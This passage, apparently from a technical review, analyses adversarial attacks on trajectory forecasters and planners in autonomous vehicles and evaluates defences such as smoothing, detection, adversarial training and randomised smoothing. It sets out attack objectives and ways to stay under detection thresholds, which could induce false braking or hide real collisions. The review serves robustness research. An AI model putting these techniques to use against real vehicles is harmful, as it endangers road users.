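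Checking each forecast on its own is probably not enough. In tests by Mohan and colleagues, attacked forecasts often stayed smooth and physically possible while leaving the lane or overshooting a turn.

The ego vehicle can also compare its old forecasts with what the agent did next. If the forecasts keep showing the neighbour moving into the ego vehicle's lane at 1 metre per second, but a second later it is still in the middle of its own lane, the older forecasts were wrong by a metre, all in the same direction. This could expose a steady attack that causes no jumps, though a driver who starts to change lanes and gives up would look similar. The evidence also takes about a second to build up, and the planner may already have braked by then. If the attacker has corrupted the track itself, the check may fail completely, because the ego vehicle would be comparing its forecasts with the same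 false positions.

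## How a wrong forecast changes the plan

A two-metre forecast error can cause hard braking by the ego vehicle, hide a real danger, or have no effect. The outcome depends mostly on the direction of the error and on how the planner uses the forecast.

### What the planner does with a forecast

Many planners solve an optimisation problem several times a second. *Closing the Loop* gives a general version, which simplifies to

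$$\min_{u}\;\sum_k \Big[J(z_k,u_k)+\lambda\,\phi\big(\lVert z_k-\hat p_k\rVert\big)\Big],\qquad z_{k+1}=f(z_k,u_k).$$

Here $z_k$ is the ego vehicle's position at step $k$, $u_k$ is its steering and acceleration, $f$ describes how it moves, and $\hat p_k$ is the forecast position of another agent. The cost $J$ penalises slow progress, straying from the route and jerky driving. The collision cost $\phi$ grows as the ego vehicle gets closer to the forecast position, so a small change in the forecast usually shifts the plan only slightly.

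Yielding rules can respond much more abruptly. Suppose the ego vehicle yields to any car forecast to enter its lane. A neighbouring car in the middle of its own lane has about a metre to spare on each side. A forecast that drifts 0.9 metres towards the ego vehicle then has no effect, but a drift of 1.1 metres triggers braking.

UniAD and VAD use learned attention instead. Training determines how strongly each agent affects the plan, so a tester can't calculate that effect from a formula and has to measure it by changing the agent's features.

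Planners also differ in how many forecasts they use. *Closing the Loop* describes a common type that uses only the most probable forecast for each agent and relies on frequent replanning to correct mistakes. A contingency planner prepares several plans for different futures but keeps their first steps identical, so the ego vehicle can wait before committing to one. If an attack raises the probability of a cut-in from 0.08 to 0.55 without changing any predicted path, a planner of the first type suddenly starts braking. A contingency planner changes its plan less if it had already allowed for the cut-in.

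### Where the error points

Braking to a stop from speed $v$ within a distance $d$ requires a deceleration of

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2d}.$$

If the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second and the forecast wrongly shows a car crossing its path 20 metres ahead, the ego vehicle must brake at 5.6 metres per second squared to stop in time. That is hard braking, but most cars can do it. If the false crossing is only 10 metres ahead, the required deceleration is 11.3 metres per second squared, slightly more than in a typical emergency stop.

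ADE doesn't capture this difference. The forecasts in this table all have an average error of 1.85 metres, and the neighbouring car is in the lane to the left:

| What the neighbour really does | Forecast error | Likely response of the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight | To the right, into the ego vehicle's lane | Brakes for nothing |
| Drives straight | To the left, away from the ego vehicle | None |
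| Cuts in | To the left, so it seems to stay in its lane | Fails to brake for a real danger |
| Cuts in | To the right, so it seems to cut in more sharply | Brakes, perhaps slightly too hard |

The same leftward shift in the forecast is harmless in one case and could cause a crash in another, so a test has to record what the neighbour actually did as well as the direction of the error.

The same noise can lead to different outcomes depending on its timing. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) studies this in a simple simulated world with no cars, where an agent has to choose between two goals. With noise on the one variable that determined the right goal, the agent succeeded in 197 of 240 runs, walked into a hazard in 35 and ran out of time in 8. The result depended on whether the noise changed the agent's belief at the moments when it had to decide, which the total prediction error didn't show.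 Likewise, a forecast that is briefly wrong while the ego vehicle is choosing whether to enter a junction may matter more than a larger error a few seconds earlier.

### Braking for a danger that isn't there

Zhang, Hu and colleagues give the best-known example of a false alarm. In a scene from ApolloScape, a car drives straight ahead next to the ego vehicle. The attack shifts each of the car's positions by up to 0.5 metres over three seconds, which raises the average error of GRIP++'s forecasts towards the ego vehicle from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. In the first three frames, the forecast path crosses the ego vehicle's path and looks like a lane change.

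The researchers worked out the response from the open-source planning code of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese driving system. The ego vehicle would try to stop behind the crossing point, which requires a deceleration of 12 metres per second squared. This exceeds the software's limit for normal driving and probably what the tyres could deliver, so the figure is better understood as a measure of how urgent the false danger looks than as observed braking. A car following closely could still rear-end the ego vehicle.

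The average error of 1.27 metres is well below the 1.85 metres that Zhang, Hu and colleagues treat as likely to affect driving. But that average covers several forecasts, and just one that crosses the planner's path may be enough to change its plan. When the researchers trained GRIP++ to resist the attack, the error fell by 28%, to 0.91 metres, but the required braking halved, to 6 metres per second squared. If the car's speed was the same, the false crossing point was twice as far away.

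They also reproduced a false lane change in Apollo 6.0, whose forecaster took two seconds of history at ten positions per second. In the LGSVL driving simulator, the ego vehicle braked. This shows the effect can occur in a complete driving system with a different forecaster, but it is a single scenario, and they don't report how hard the car braked.

Errors along the lane can also cause needless braking. In another of their examples, a car drives about 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle at an almost constant speed. The attack raised the average backward error from 0.22 to 2.99 metres, and at one moment the forecast path was only half as long as before. If both cars were travelling at 15 metres per second, halving a three-second forecast would put the car ahead 22.5 metres further on instead of 45. The ego vehicle would cover 45 metres in that time, so it would seem about to hit the other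 car.

In the closed-loop test by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, falsified data from a cooperating car made the ego vehicle brake needlessly on 9 of 12 roads. The vehicle lost an average of 11.7 kilometres per hour, or 52% of its speed, within a second. That is a deceleration of about 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but far from an emergency stop. The speeds were low, so the same attack on a motorway could have different consequences.

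False alarms aren't always easy to create. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues tried to make Trajectron++ predict that a left-turning car would hit the ego vehicle. Realistic changes to the car's controls raised the share of forecasts showing a collision only from 1.5% to about 2%.

### Hiding a real collision

A concealed collision is potentially worse, because the ego vehicle keeps driving towards something it should avoid. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues designed an attack for this purpose. It alters both the history and the future of the left-turning car to minimise

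$$l=\min_t\,\lVert \tilde y(t)-y_{\text{ego}}(t)\rVert+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \tilde p(t)-p(t)\rVert .$$

In the first term, $\tilde y$ is the car's altered future path and $y_{\text{ego}}$ is the ego vehicle's path, so making this term small steers the car into the ego vehicle. In the second, $\tilde p$ and $p$ are the average forecasts from the altered and original histories. Keeping them close keeps the forecast close to what it was before the attack.

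| How the attack changes the history | Altered paths that hit the ego vehicle | Forecasts that show a collision | Largest shift in the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 74% | 2% | 0.42–0.47 m |
| Positions, within dataset limits | 71% | 2% | 0.45–0.48 m |
| Controls | 72% | 2% | 0.05–0.07 m |

When the attack changed the controls, 72.3% of the altered paths hit the ego vehicle, but only 1.8% of the forecasts included a collision. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues conclude that the attack deceived the forecasting model. The average forecast error, measured against the original future, was 0.11 to 0.12 metres, about the same as without an attack, so a test based on that error would not detect the attack.

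Another possible reading of these results is that the crashes come mainly from what the turning car does after the forecast. The second term of the objective is zero if the history doesn't change, so there is little reason for the attack to change it. The collision rate was also nearly the same whether the history moved by 5 centimetres or almost 50. Accelerating by an extra 2 metres per second squared for 1.2 seconds moves the turning car 1.4 metres further along its path, which may be enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

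A simple control would keep the original history and alter only the future. If about 72% of the cars still hit the ego vehicle, the attack hasn't fooled the forecaster, because the input contained no sign of the collision and any other forecaster would have missed it too. A planner could then prevent such collisions only by leaving room for paths the other car could physically take, however unlikely they seem.

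The ego vehicle in this test had no planner and drove at a constant speed. A real vehicle's planner would get new forecasts as the turn developed, but it might not have time to use them. For example, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second, 15 metres from the junction, would have to brake at 7.5 metres per second squared to stop in time. If it detected the danger 0.3 seconds later, it would have only 10.5 metres left and would have to brake at 10.7 metres per second squared.

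In a closed-loop test by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the ego vehicle's lane, and the attack shifts the stopped vehicle's detected position out of the lane. The ego vehicle braked late in 4 of 10 runs, when the time to collision had fallen from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. Stopping from speed $v$ with a time to collision $t$ takes a deceleration of $v/2t$. At 22 kilometres per hour, 1.5 seconds still allows a gentle stop at 2 metres per second squared. In the worst run, though, the ego vehicle was still travelling at that speed with 0.1 seconds left, so it could not stop in time.

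A forecast can also show a real lane change too late. In the example by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, the delay was 2.5 seconds, during which an ego vehicle at 15 metres per second would have travelled 37.5 metres.

### Metrics that account for the planner

One way to make a forecasting score more relevant is to give more weight to the agents that matter to the plan. *AdvDO* uses a metric of this kind, which Ivanovic and Pavone proposed in 2021. It measures how much the planner's cost $C$ would change if the forecast for agent $i$ moved slightly. A simple version is

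$$\text{weighted error}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\Big\lVert\frac{\partial C}{\partial \hat p_i}\Big\rVert ,$$

where $e_i$ is the forecast error for agent $i$. Suppose the car next to the ego vehicle has an error of 1 metre and a weight of 0.9, while a car far behind has an error of 4 metres and a weight of 0.1. The plain average is 2.5 metres, but the weighted error is only 1.3.

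*AdvDO*'s attack raised ordinary ADE by 70% to 85%, depending on the forecaster, but weighted ADE by only 40% to 53%. Some of the added error evidently fell on agents that made little difference to the plan, which isn't surprising because the attack was designed to maximise ordinary ADE. An attack on weighted ADE might do more harm to the plan with the same change to the path.

The weights have two weaknesses in adversarial tests. They give an error towards the ego vehicle the same weight as an equal error away from it. They also depend on a slope, which describes only small changes. If the tester calculates that slope at the forecast position, and an attack makes an approaching car appear to stay well clear, the collision cost is flat there and the metric would give almost no weight to the most dangerous error.

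A more direct test is to run the planner twice, once with the forecast $\hat p$ and once with the agents' true future $p$, and compare the two plans:

$$R=C\big(\tau(\hat p),p\big)-C\big(\tau(p),p\big).$$

Here $\tau(\hat p)$ is the plan based on the forecast, and $C(\cdot,p)$ is its cost given what the agents actually did. A false alarm adds the cost of needless braking, and a forecast that hides a collision adds the much higher cost of a crash. The measure assumes that the other agents would have behaved the same way whichever plan the ego vehicle followed, which becomes less realistic as the plans diverge.

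### When replanning helps

Replanning limits the damage from a short false alarm. If the ego vehicle brakes at 5.6 metres per second squared for half a second and the forecast then recovers, the vehicle has lost 2.8 metres per second and can speed up again. If the false forecast persists, the ego vehicle stops after 2.7 seconds.

A concealed danger is harder to recover from, because the distance the ego vehicle has already covered is gone. The table shows the braking needed at 15 metres per second if the correct forecast of a real crossing arrives late:

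| Delay | Crossing 20 m ahead at first | Crossing 40 m ahead at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 9.0 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 22.5 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |

At 40 metres, two missed half-second updates are tolerable. At 20 metres, even one leaves the ego vehicle with an emergency stop.

*AdvDO* tested two planners on nuScenes, first with a single six-second plan and then with a new plan every half-second. The rule-based planner always stays in the middle of a lane. The other samples possible paths and uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises the car's motion over the next few seconds. The table shows the number of scenes, out of 150, that ended badly under attack:

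| Outcome | One six-second plan | New plan every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, rule-based planner | 26 | 12 |
| Collision, MPC planner | 10 | 7 |
| Off the road, MPC planner | 43 | 23 |

The rule-based planner can't dodge an oncoming car, which explains why it had more collisions. The MPC planner can swerve, but it often went off the road, so a test that counted only collisions would miss most of its failures.

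There were 30% to 54% fewer failures with replanning, but the attack was also different. In the replanning test, it used one continuous path to mislead six successive forecasts, which usually produces smaller errors than attacking a single forecast. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from replanning. *AdvDO* also gives no failure counts for the same planners without an attack, so some of the failures may have other causes.

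The other cars replayed their recorded paths, so they couldn't react. In one example, the attack made the ego vehicle stop, and a car hit it from behind. A human driver in that car might have braked in time. On the other hand, replayed traffic can't include new dangers created by drivers responding to the ego vehicle.

### When feedback makes the error worse

In a closed loop, a bad plan can move the ego vehicle to a position where its next plan is worse. Suppose a learned planner lets the vehicle drift half a metre out of its lane. If the planner was trained mostly on data from cars in the middle of their lanes, it may handle the new view badly and let the vehicle drift further.

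*RobustE2E* reports a possible example of a wrong forecast changing the plan. The researchers ran ST-P3, an older end-to-end model, in the CARLA simulator on short and long routes in three kinds of weather. They used nuScenes to prepare one fixed noise pattern for each camera, then added it to every image while the car drove. The average driving score over six experiments fell from 88.2 to 29.5 out of 100. In one run, the car swayed, veered left and hit an oncoming vehicle. In another, it got stuck at the opposite roadside and ran out of time.

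The attack added noise to the camera images, so it could disrupt detection, mapping, forecasting and planning at once. The result therefore doesn't show how a planner responds to a wrong forecast.

*RobustE2E* concludes, plausibly but without enough evidence, that driving systems amplify the weaknesses of their models because errors accumulate. Attacks and corruptions in the open-loop tests raised ST-P3's average planning error from 1.58 to 2.88 metres, but this can't be compared with a 59-point fall in driving score because the two measures have no common scale. The noise also stayed on in every frame, so the car would have driven badly even if errors didn't build up. A better test would switch the noise off after one second to see whether the loop corrects the error and the car returns to its lane, or the loop enlarges the error and the car keeps drifting.

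Frequent replanning can cause trouble if the forecasts keep changing. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), inconsistent forecasts can lead a planner to misjudge other drivers' intentions and become too cautious or erratic. Training in a closed loop, with traffic that reacts to the model, can reduce some of these problems. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), models that predict the ego vehicle's own path had up to 27% fewer collisions on nuScenes at high replanning rates when trained this way. In denser traffic from another dataset, the reduction was up to 79.5%.

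### Tests that isolate the forecast

To find out how much the forecaster contributes to a crash, a tester can change only the forecasts. *Closing the Loop* does this with ordinary errors instead of adversarial ones. It combines several forecasters with two planners in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives. The 50 scenes involve conflicts such as merging, lane changes and pedestrian crossings, and the other agents replay their recorded paths. An "oracle" supplies perfect forecasts by reading those paths in advance.

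The table gives each planner's driving score (from 0 to 1) and collision rate. The instability score measures how much the forecast changes from one step to the next, relative to the agent's speed.

| Forecaster | minADE (m) | Instability | Planner using one forecast | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0.746 (12%) | 0.881 (2%) |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 3.18 | 0.654 (14%) | 0.837 (6%) |
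| MTR | 0.94 | 2.61 | 0.697 (12%) | 0.818 (8%) |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 2.82 | 0.697 (16%) | 0.850 (2%) |
| AutoBot | 1.07 | 5.46 | 0.585 (14%) | 0.790 (8%) |
| Simple motion rules | 1.52 | 1.04 | 0.697 (18%) | 0.748 (4%) |

The planner that uses one forecast scored as well overall with simple rules about speed and turning as it did with MTR, and better than with AutoBot, even though the rules made larger errors. The researchers suggest that AutoBot's unstable forecasts made this planner change its plan repeatedly. The contingency planner was less sensitive to changes in the forecast and had fewer collisions, whichever forecaster it used. It also drove more slowly, at about 8.2 metres per second with the learned forecasters, compared with 9.3 for the other planner.

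Even with perfect forecasts, the planner that used one forecast crashed in 6 of the 50 scenes. Researchers who test an attack without an oracle could easily attribute such crashes to the forecaster. Most differences in collision rate between forecasters are also too small to interpret, since one scene accounts for two percentage points.

The contingency planner's score held up until the average error reached about 1.3 metres. Using this figure as a safety limit for attacks would be risky, because ordinary errors point in many directions and many don't affect the plan, whereas an attacker can aim a 1.3-metre error at the ego vehicle's lane. An adversarial version of this experiment would run every scene with the attacked forecast, with a random error of the same size, and with the oracle. If a crash disappears with the oracle, a wrong forecast caused it.

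It's harder to swap forecasts in a learned planner, which may never output them. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, edited them inside three driving models that take the positions of cars and a map as input. First they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a neighbouring car's feature vector and guesses which cell of an 8-by-8 grid the car will occupy one to four seconds later. The probe's weights $w_l^s$ for cell $l$ at future time $s$ point in the direction that makes the model's internal forecast move towards that cell. They then changed the car's feature vector $g$ to

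$$g'=g+\frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}w_l^s,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $S$ contains the four future times. A second probe read the ego vehicle's plan from a later layer.

Researchers moved the neighbour's forecast into the ego vehicle's path in some cases and replaced a wrong forecast with the correct one in others. The decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a model trained to imitate drivers, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for SMART, a recent model that forecasts several cars together. Correcting a forecast often restored a sensible plan, although they tried this in only 34 cases. Some plans were fine even though the forecast was wrong.

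This is good evidence that these models use their internal forecasts when planning. But the grid cells are about 12.5 metres wide, so the edits were far larger than most errors that a perturbed track causes. The second probe also shows only what the model seems to be planning, not what the car would do. Adding a random vector of the same length would be a useful control, since almost any large change to the features might alter the plan.

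Jeon and colleagues also found that, before a collision, the imitation model's features showed the other car clearly only in the last second. At 15 metres per second, braking in time would then take a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, so a tester needs to check how late the model reacts without an attack. The models left the road more often when the researchers removed all the other cars, although an empty road should be easier. A learned planner may therefore depend on cars that are irrelevant to its route, and an attack could exploit this.

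### Bad plans without a wrong forecast

Some attacks can change the plan without changing the forecast for another agent. DERAIL, the attack in *Off the Rails*, alters the camera images so that planners that pick the highest-scoring path from a fixed set choose a dangerous one.

Picking the highest score blocks the gradient, so the attacker replaces it with a weighted average of all the paths:

$$\hat\tau=\sum_v \operatorname{softmax}(\beta\,\ell)_v\;\tau^{(v)}.$$

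Here $\ell_v$ is the score of path $\tau^{(v)}$, and a higher $\beta$ gives the best-scoring paths more weight. PGD then changes the front camera image to push this average path forwards, to the side or into abrupt braking. None of these aims involves the position of another car. A collision can happen because the ego vehicle drives on when it should have slowed down.

The table shows collision rates on NAVSIM. Both attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255.

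| Planner | No attack | PGD on the training loss | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 9.1% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 29.8% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.7% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 8.0% | 25.8% |

The GTRS-Dense planner's collision rate more than triples under an attack meant to cause unsafe driving, but the planner seems almost unaffected by ordinary PGD, which is designed only to raise the training loss. Testing with ordinary PGD alone would wrongly suggest that the planner is robust.

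The noise may still distort the planner's information about other cars, because the same image features contain that information. *Off the Rails* doesn't measure this, so the share of collisions that occurred when the planner had accurate information about the traffic is unknown. A probe like the one Jeon and colleagues used could help measure that share. NAVSIM also requires only one four-second path, so the test doesn't show whether the planner would recover at the next step.

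Printed patches would be easier for an outsider to use than noise in the camera feed. *Off the Rails* simulated them by pasting one pattern onto vehicles in the images. Across all the drives tested, this raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, while a random pattern raised it to 2.2%. GTRS-DP's rate rose much less, from 9.3% to 10.7%. On a single drive, the random pattern raised DiffusionDrive's rate from 16.7% to 25%, although *Off the Rails* describes the rates with random patterns as unchanged. Judging by the percentages, this drive had only about 12 scenes, so one extra collision would account for the rise.

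A false map can also mislead the planner. *Adversarial Perspectives on Security in AI-Driven Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from City University of Hong Kong, found that models which build a map while driving are biased toward symmetrical roads. Flashlights or patches beside a fork or merge can exploit this bias and make the model draw the wrong road layout, which leads to unsafe plans even if the forecasts for the other cars are right.

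## Defences and how to test them

A defence can clean a track before the forecaster uses it, or train the model to tolerate bad input. Both can make forecasts less accurate on every drive, while attacks are presumably rare, so a test has to measure the error on clean data as well as under attack. The test also needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who doesn't know that the ego vehicle smooths its tracks may use the whole perturbation budget on a zigzag that the smoother removes.

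### Smoothing and data augmentation

Zhang, Hu and colleagues noticed that their adversarial paths often changed acceleration, which ordinary paths rarely do. One of their defences is a linear smoother, which replaces each position with a weighted average of nearby positions. A simple version is

$$\tilde p_t=\tfrac14\,p_{t-1}+\tfrac12\,p_t+\tfrac14\,p_{t+1}.$$

Smoothing removes jitter from a track but leaves a steady drift untouched. Suppose a filter averages each position with its two neighbours, using weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If an attack shifts three successive positions by 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2 metres, the smoothed shift in the middle is $0.05-0.10+0.05=0$. If the shifts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres, the middle one stays at 0.2. The latest position, which often matters most to the forecast, has no later neighbour, and averaging it with older positions alone would place a moving car behind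 its true position.

A forecaster trained on raw tracks is less accurate on smoothed ones. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues smoothed tracks only at test time, the error under attack on ApolloScape fell by 13%, but the normal error rose by 28%. They therefore smoothed the training data too. They also tried data augmentation, which adds random perturbations to some training tracks within the same motion limits as the attack. Augmentation reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack by 24%. Smoothing worked well for FQA, which relies mainly on the last two positions.

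Smoothing and augmentation together reduced the error under attack by 26% on average but raised the normal error by 11%. The attacker knew about the defence, and PGD can compute gradients through a linear smoother, but 26% is still a modest gain. If ADE, which the attack had raised by 239%, fell by the same proportion, it would still be about 2.5 times the original normal error.

A later test on another forecaster and dataset gave a similar result. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, the same combination reduced AgentFormer's ADE on nuScenes by 23% under attack but raised it by 15% on clean data.

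### Why most alarms are false

Smoothing would add less error in normal conditions if the ego vehicle applied it only to suspicious tracks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a detector that flags a track when the variance of its acceleration exceeds a threshold. This rule worked better than a trained classifier. It caught 88% of adversarial tracks but also flagged 27% of normal ones. Smoothing only the flagged tracks reduced the error under attack by 12% and raised the error in normal conditions by 6%, compared with 28% when all tracks were smoothed.

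Suppose one track in 10,000 is adversarial. Out of a million tracks, 100 are adversarial, and the detector catches 88 of them. It also flags 27% of the other 999,900, or about 270,000 normal tracks. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.88\times0.0001}{0.88\times0.0001+0.27\times0.9999}\approx0.0003,$$

or about 0.03%. Only one alarm in roughly 3,000 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 27% to about 0.009%.

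The harm from false alarms depends on how the ego vehicle responds. With 20 agents nearby, the detector would falsely flag about five. Braking for each one would be dangerous, so an alarm can't justify an emergency manoeuvre. It can reasonably trigger a milder response, such as smoothing the flagged agents' tracks, which does limited harm.

An attacker who knows the rule can also avoid large changes in acceleration. In the earlier example with a budget of 0.2 metres, alternating shifts needed a peak acceleration of 3.2 metres per second squared, while a steady drift needed only 0.3. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no detection rate for attacks designed to stay below the threshold, so the 88% rate probably overstates how often the detector would catch an attacker who knows about it.

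### Adversarial training of forecasters

Random perturbations rarely resemble the worst case. Adversarial training computes a harmful perturbation for each training example and teaches the model to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation is the attack, usually a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. The attack has to start again for every batch because the model keeps changing. With two PGD steps, each update needs about three passes through the model instead of one.

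*AdvDO* trained AgentFormer in this way on its own drivable attacks. ADE under attack fell from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, removing 54% of the error the attack had added. The miss rate fell from 44.0% to 36.4% under attack but rose almost as much on clean data, from 28.2% to 35.1%. The share of forecasts that left the road on clean data also rose, from 4.7% to 8.1%.

The results of adversarial training depended on the attack used. When *AdvDO* trained the forecaster on perturbations from the older position search, ADE under the drivable attack fell only to 2.81 metres, and the clean miss rate rose further, to 37.8%. Training on paths that no car can drive seems to reduce the model's accuracy by preparing it for situations that never occur.

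*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* introduced RobustTraj, an adversarial training method that reduces the loss of accuracy on clean tracks. Forecasters such as AgentFormer draw random numbers to produce varied futures, and this randomness makes the attack's gradient noisy. RobustTraj replaces the random draw with its most likely value while it computes the perturbation. It also trains on clean tracks alongside the attacked ones, penalises large changes that the attack causes in the encoded history, and adds realistic paths from a bicycle model to the training data.

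The table compares it with other defences on AgentFormer. The attack can move each position by up to 1 metre, and the scores count the best of five forecasts:

| Defence | ADE without attack (m) | ADE under attack (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 8.57 |
| Augmentation | 2.08 | 7.22 |
| Detection, then smoothing | 2.03 | 7.59 |
| Augmentation and smoothing in training | 2.13 | 6.62 |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.56 | 6.81 |
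| RobustTraj | 1.95 | 2.86 |

In tests of RobustTraj on a smaller version of AgentFormer, standard adversarial training gave an ADE of 9.20 metres under attack. Removing the randomness from the training attack reduced this to 4.35 metres, and adding all the other changes reduced it only to 3.82. Standard adversarial training had evidently failed mainly because its training attack was weak. The other changes mainly restored accuracy on clean data, where ADE fell from 2.55 to 2.11 metres.

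When a planner used AgentFormer's forecasts, the attack caused 10 collisions before the defence and none after it. But the attack in these tests limited only how far each position moved and didn't require a drivable path, so some of RobustTraj's large advantage comes from histories that another driver couldn't produce. Attacking the retrained model again with drivable paths would show how well it resists attacks that real drivers could carry out.

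### Module-wise training of end-to-end models

Noise can enter an end-to-end model at several points, and training on perturbed images covers only one of them. Module-wise adaptive adversarial training (MA²T), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, adds noise to UniAD at the same five points as the module-wise attack. The noise limit is 0.8 for images and 0.1 at each connection between modules. Five PGD steps adjust the noise to increase the sum of all the modules' losses, and the model then trains with that noise.

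MA²T also adjusts how much each module's loss counts. Every 100 batches, it compares each loss with its previous value and gives more weight to modules that are improving slowly. The weights in UniAD stayed close to 1, and the reported ones ended between 0.98 and 1.02, so this adjustment probably matters less than the noise. Without the adjustment, the planning error rose by 0.08 metres.

The table shows the plan's average L2 error in metres. "Image training" is standard adversarial training with PGD noise in the images:

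| Test | UniAD, no defence | UniAD, image training | UniAD, MA²T | VAD, no defence | VAD, MA²T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.08 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| PGD | 2.43 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.31 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

For UniAD, MA²T reduced the error under PGD from 2.43 to 1.72 metres but raised the error on clean data by 0.20 metres. It beat image training on clean data and against the stronger attacks, but not against FGSM. Zhang, Wang and colleagues write that MA²T consistently outperforms other methods, which the FGSM result contradicts.

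VAD gained little, as its error under attack fell by at most 0.11 metres while its error without an attack rose from 0.73 to 1.08 metres. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a reduction of 0.58 metres in their text, but their detailed results don't support that figure.

The defended VAD's reported error without an attack, 1.08 metres, also looks doubtful. The error was lower under PGD (0.89 metres) and lower still under attacks prepared on two undefended models (0.72 and 0.73 metres). A working attack shouldn't improve the plan, because an attacker can always choose to add no noise. Either the 1.08 figure is wrong or the attacks were failing, so someone needs to repeat the measurement before using MA²T on VAD.

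#### Which noise helped most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that noise between the tracker and the forecaster helps training most. They ran each setting 20 times, with noise at only one point or at every point except one. Leaving out the noise between the tracker and the forecaster also raised the planning error more than leaving out the noise at any other point.

A separate set of results gives a slightly different order. With noise at all five points, the error under PGD was 1.72 metres. It rose to 2.17 metres without the image noise, 2.13 metres without the noise between forecaster and planner, and 2.11 metres without the noise between tracker and forecaster. These last three errors are too close to rank if they come from single training runs. The 20 repeated runs are better evidence, but the advantage of the tracker's connection is probably not large.

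Retraining the tracker seems less important. The defence worked about as well with the tracker's parameters frozen, but much less well with the planner's frozen. Later modules apparently have to learn to tolerate bad agent features, which fits the view that the weakness is in the connection between modules rather than in the tracker.

#### What the attacker knew

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also attacked the defended UniAD at all five points. The defended model still had an error of about 2.5 metres under noise aimed at the plan, twice its error on clean inputs. These attacks used only five steps. The researchers chose the noise limits for training by measuring the error under PGD, so the gain may be smaller against a different attack.

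A closed-loop CARLA test of the MA²T defence added fixed noise to the camera images. The noise cut the undefended VAD model's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6. With the defence, VAD scored 35.4 according to the paper's table but 26.9 according to its text, so MA²T recovered either about 80% of the loss or about 10%. UniAD lost only 1.5 points to the noise, which left the defence little to recover. The paper gives no closed-loop scores for the defended models without noise, so whether the defence worsens normal driving is unknown.

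Even without an attack, the training reduced UniAD's planning error by an average of 0.15 metres under snow, frost, poor contrast and other natural disturbances. However, it takes a lot of computation. UniAD needed three passes through the training data, and each took a full day on eight high-end graphics processors.

### Averaging forecasts over random noise

Randomised smoothing makes $N$ copies of the observed history, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and runs the forecaster on every copy. It then combines the forecasts, for example by taking the mean or median position at each future moment. An attack that depends on exact positions loses some of its effect when noise shifts them.

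Unlike the other defences, this one can come with a mathematical bound. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, apply it to pedestrian forecasts. Let $q_p$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts fall, for one coordinate at one future moment. If the whole perturbation has a length of at most $R$, the median forecast $\tilde f$ satisfies

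$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;\tilde f(x+\delta)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(x),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $R$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.2 metres, $\Phi(1)=0.84$. The forecast must then stay between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy forecasts, whatever the attacker does within that limit.

For the rule that extends the latest speed, smoothing provides a guarantee but no extra robustness. At two positions per second, noise of 0.2 metres gives the rule's three-second forecast a standard deviation of 1.84 metres, so the bound allows an error of 1.84 metres either way. Without smoothing, the worst perturbation of total length 0.2 metres could shift the forecast by exactly the same amount. Smoothing helps more with a forecaster that switches suddenly from "stays in lane" to "cuts in", because averaging makes the switch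 gradual.

Bounding the mean forecast requires a known range of possible outputs, which Bahari and colleagues take from the training data. The bound can be very loose. If the range is 20 metres wide and the mean forecast lies in the middle, the bound for $R=\sigma$ is 6.8 metres in either direction, even if all the noisy forecasts nearly agree.

Noise in the input histories makes forecasts less accurate, so Bahari and colleagues filter the histories before the forecaster uses them. For a forecaster with several outputs, they certify the forecast closest to the true path, but the ego vehicle can't identify that forecast while driving.

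#### The March 2026 evaluation

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues tested whether randomised smoothing reduces errors from drivable attacks in practice. They averaged 20 forecasts and added noise either to the positions or to the controls, meaning acceleration and steering. Noise in the controls keeps the sampled paths smoother. The table shows ADE in metres for noise equivalent to 0.25 metres:

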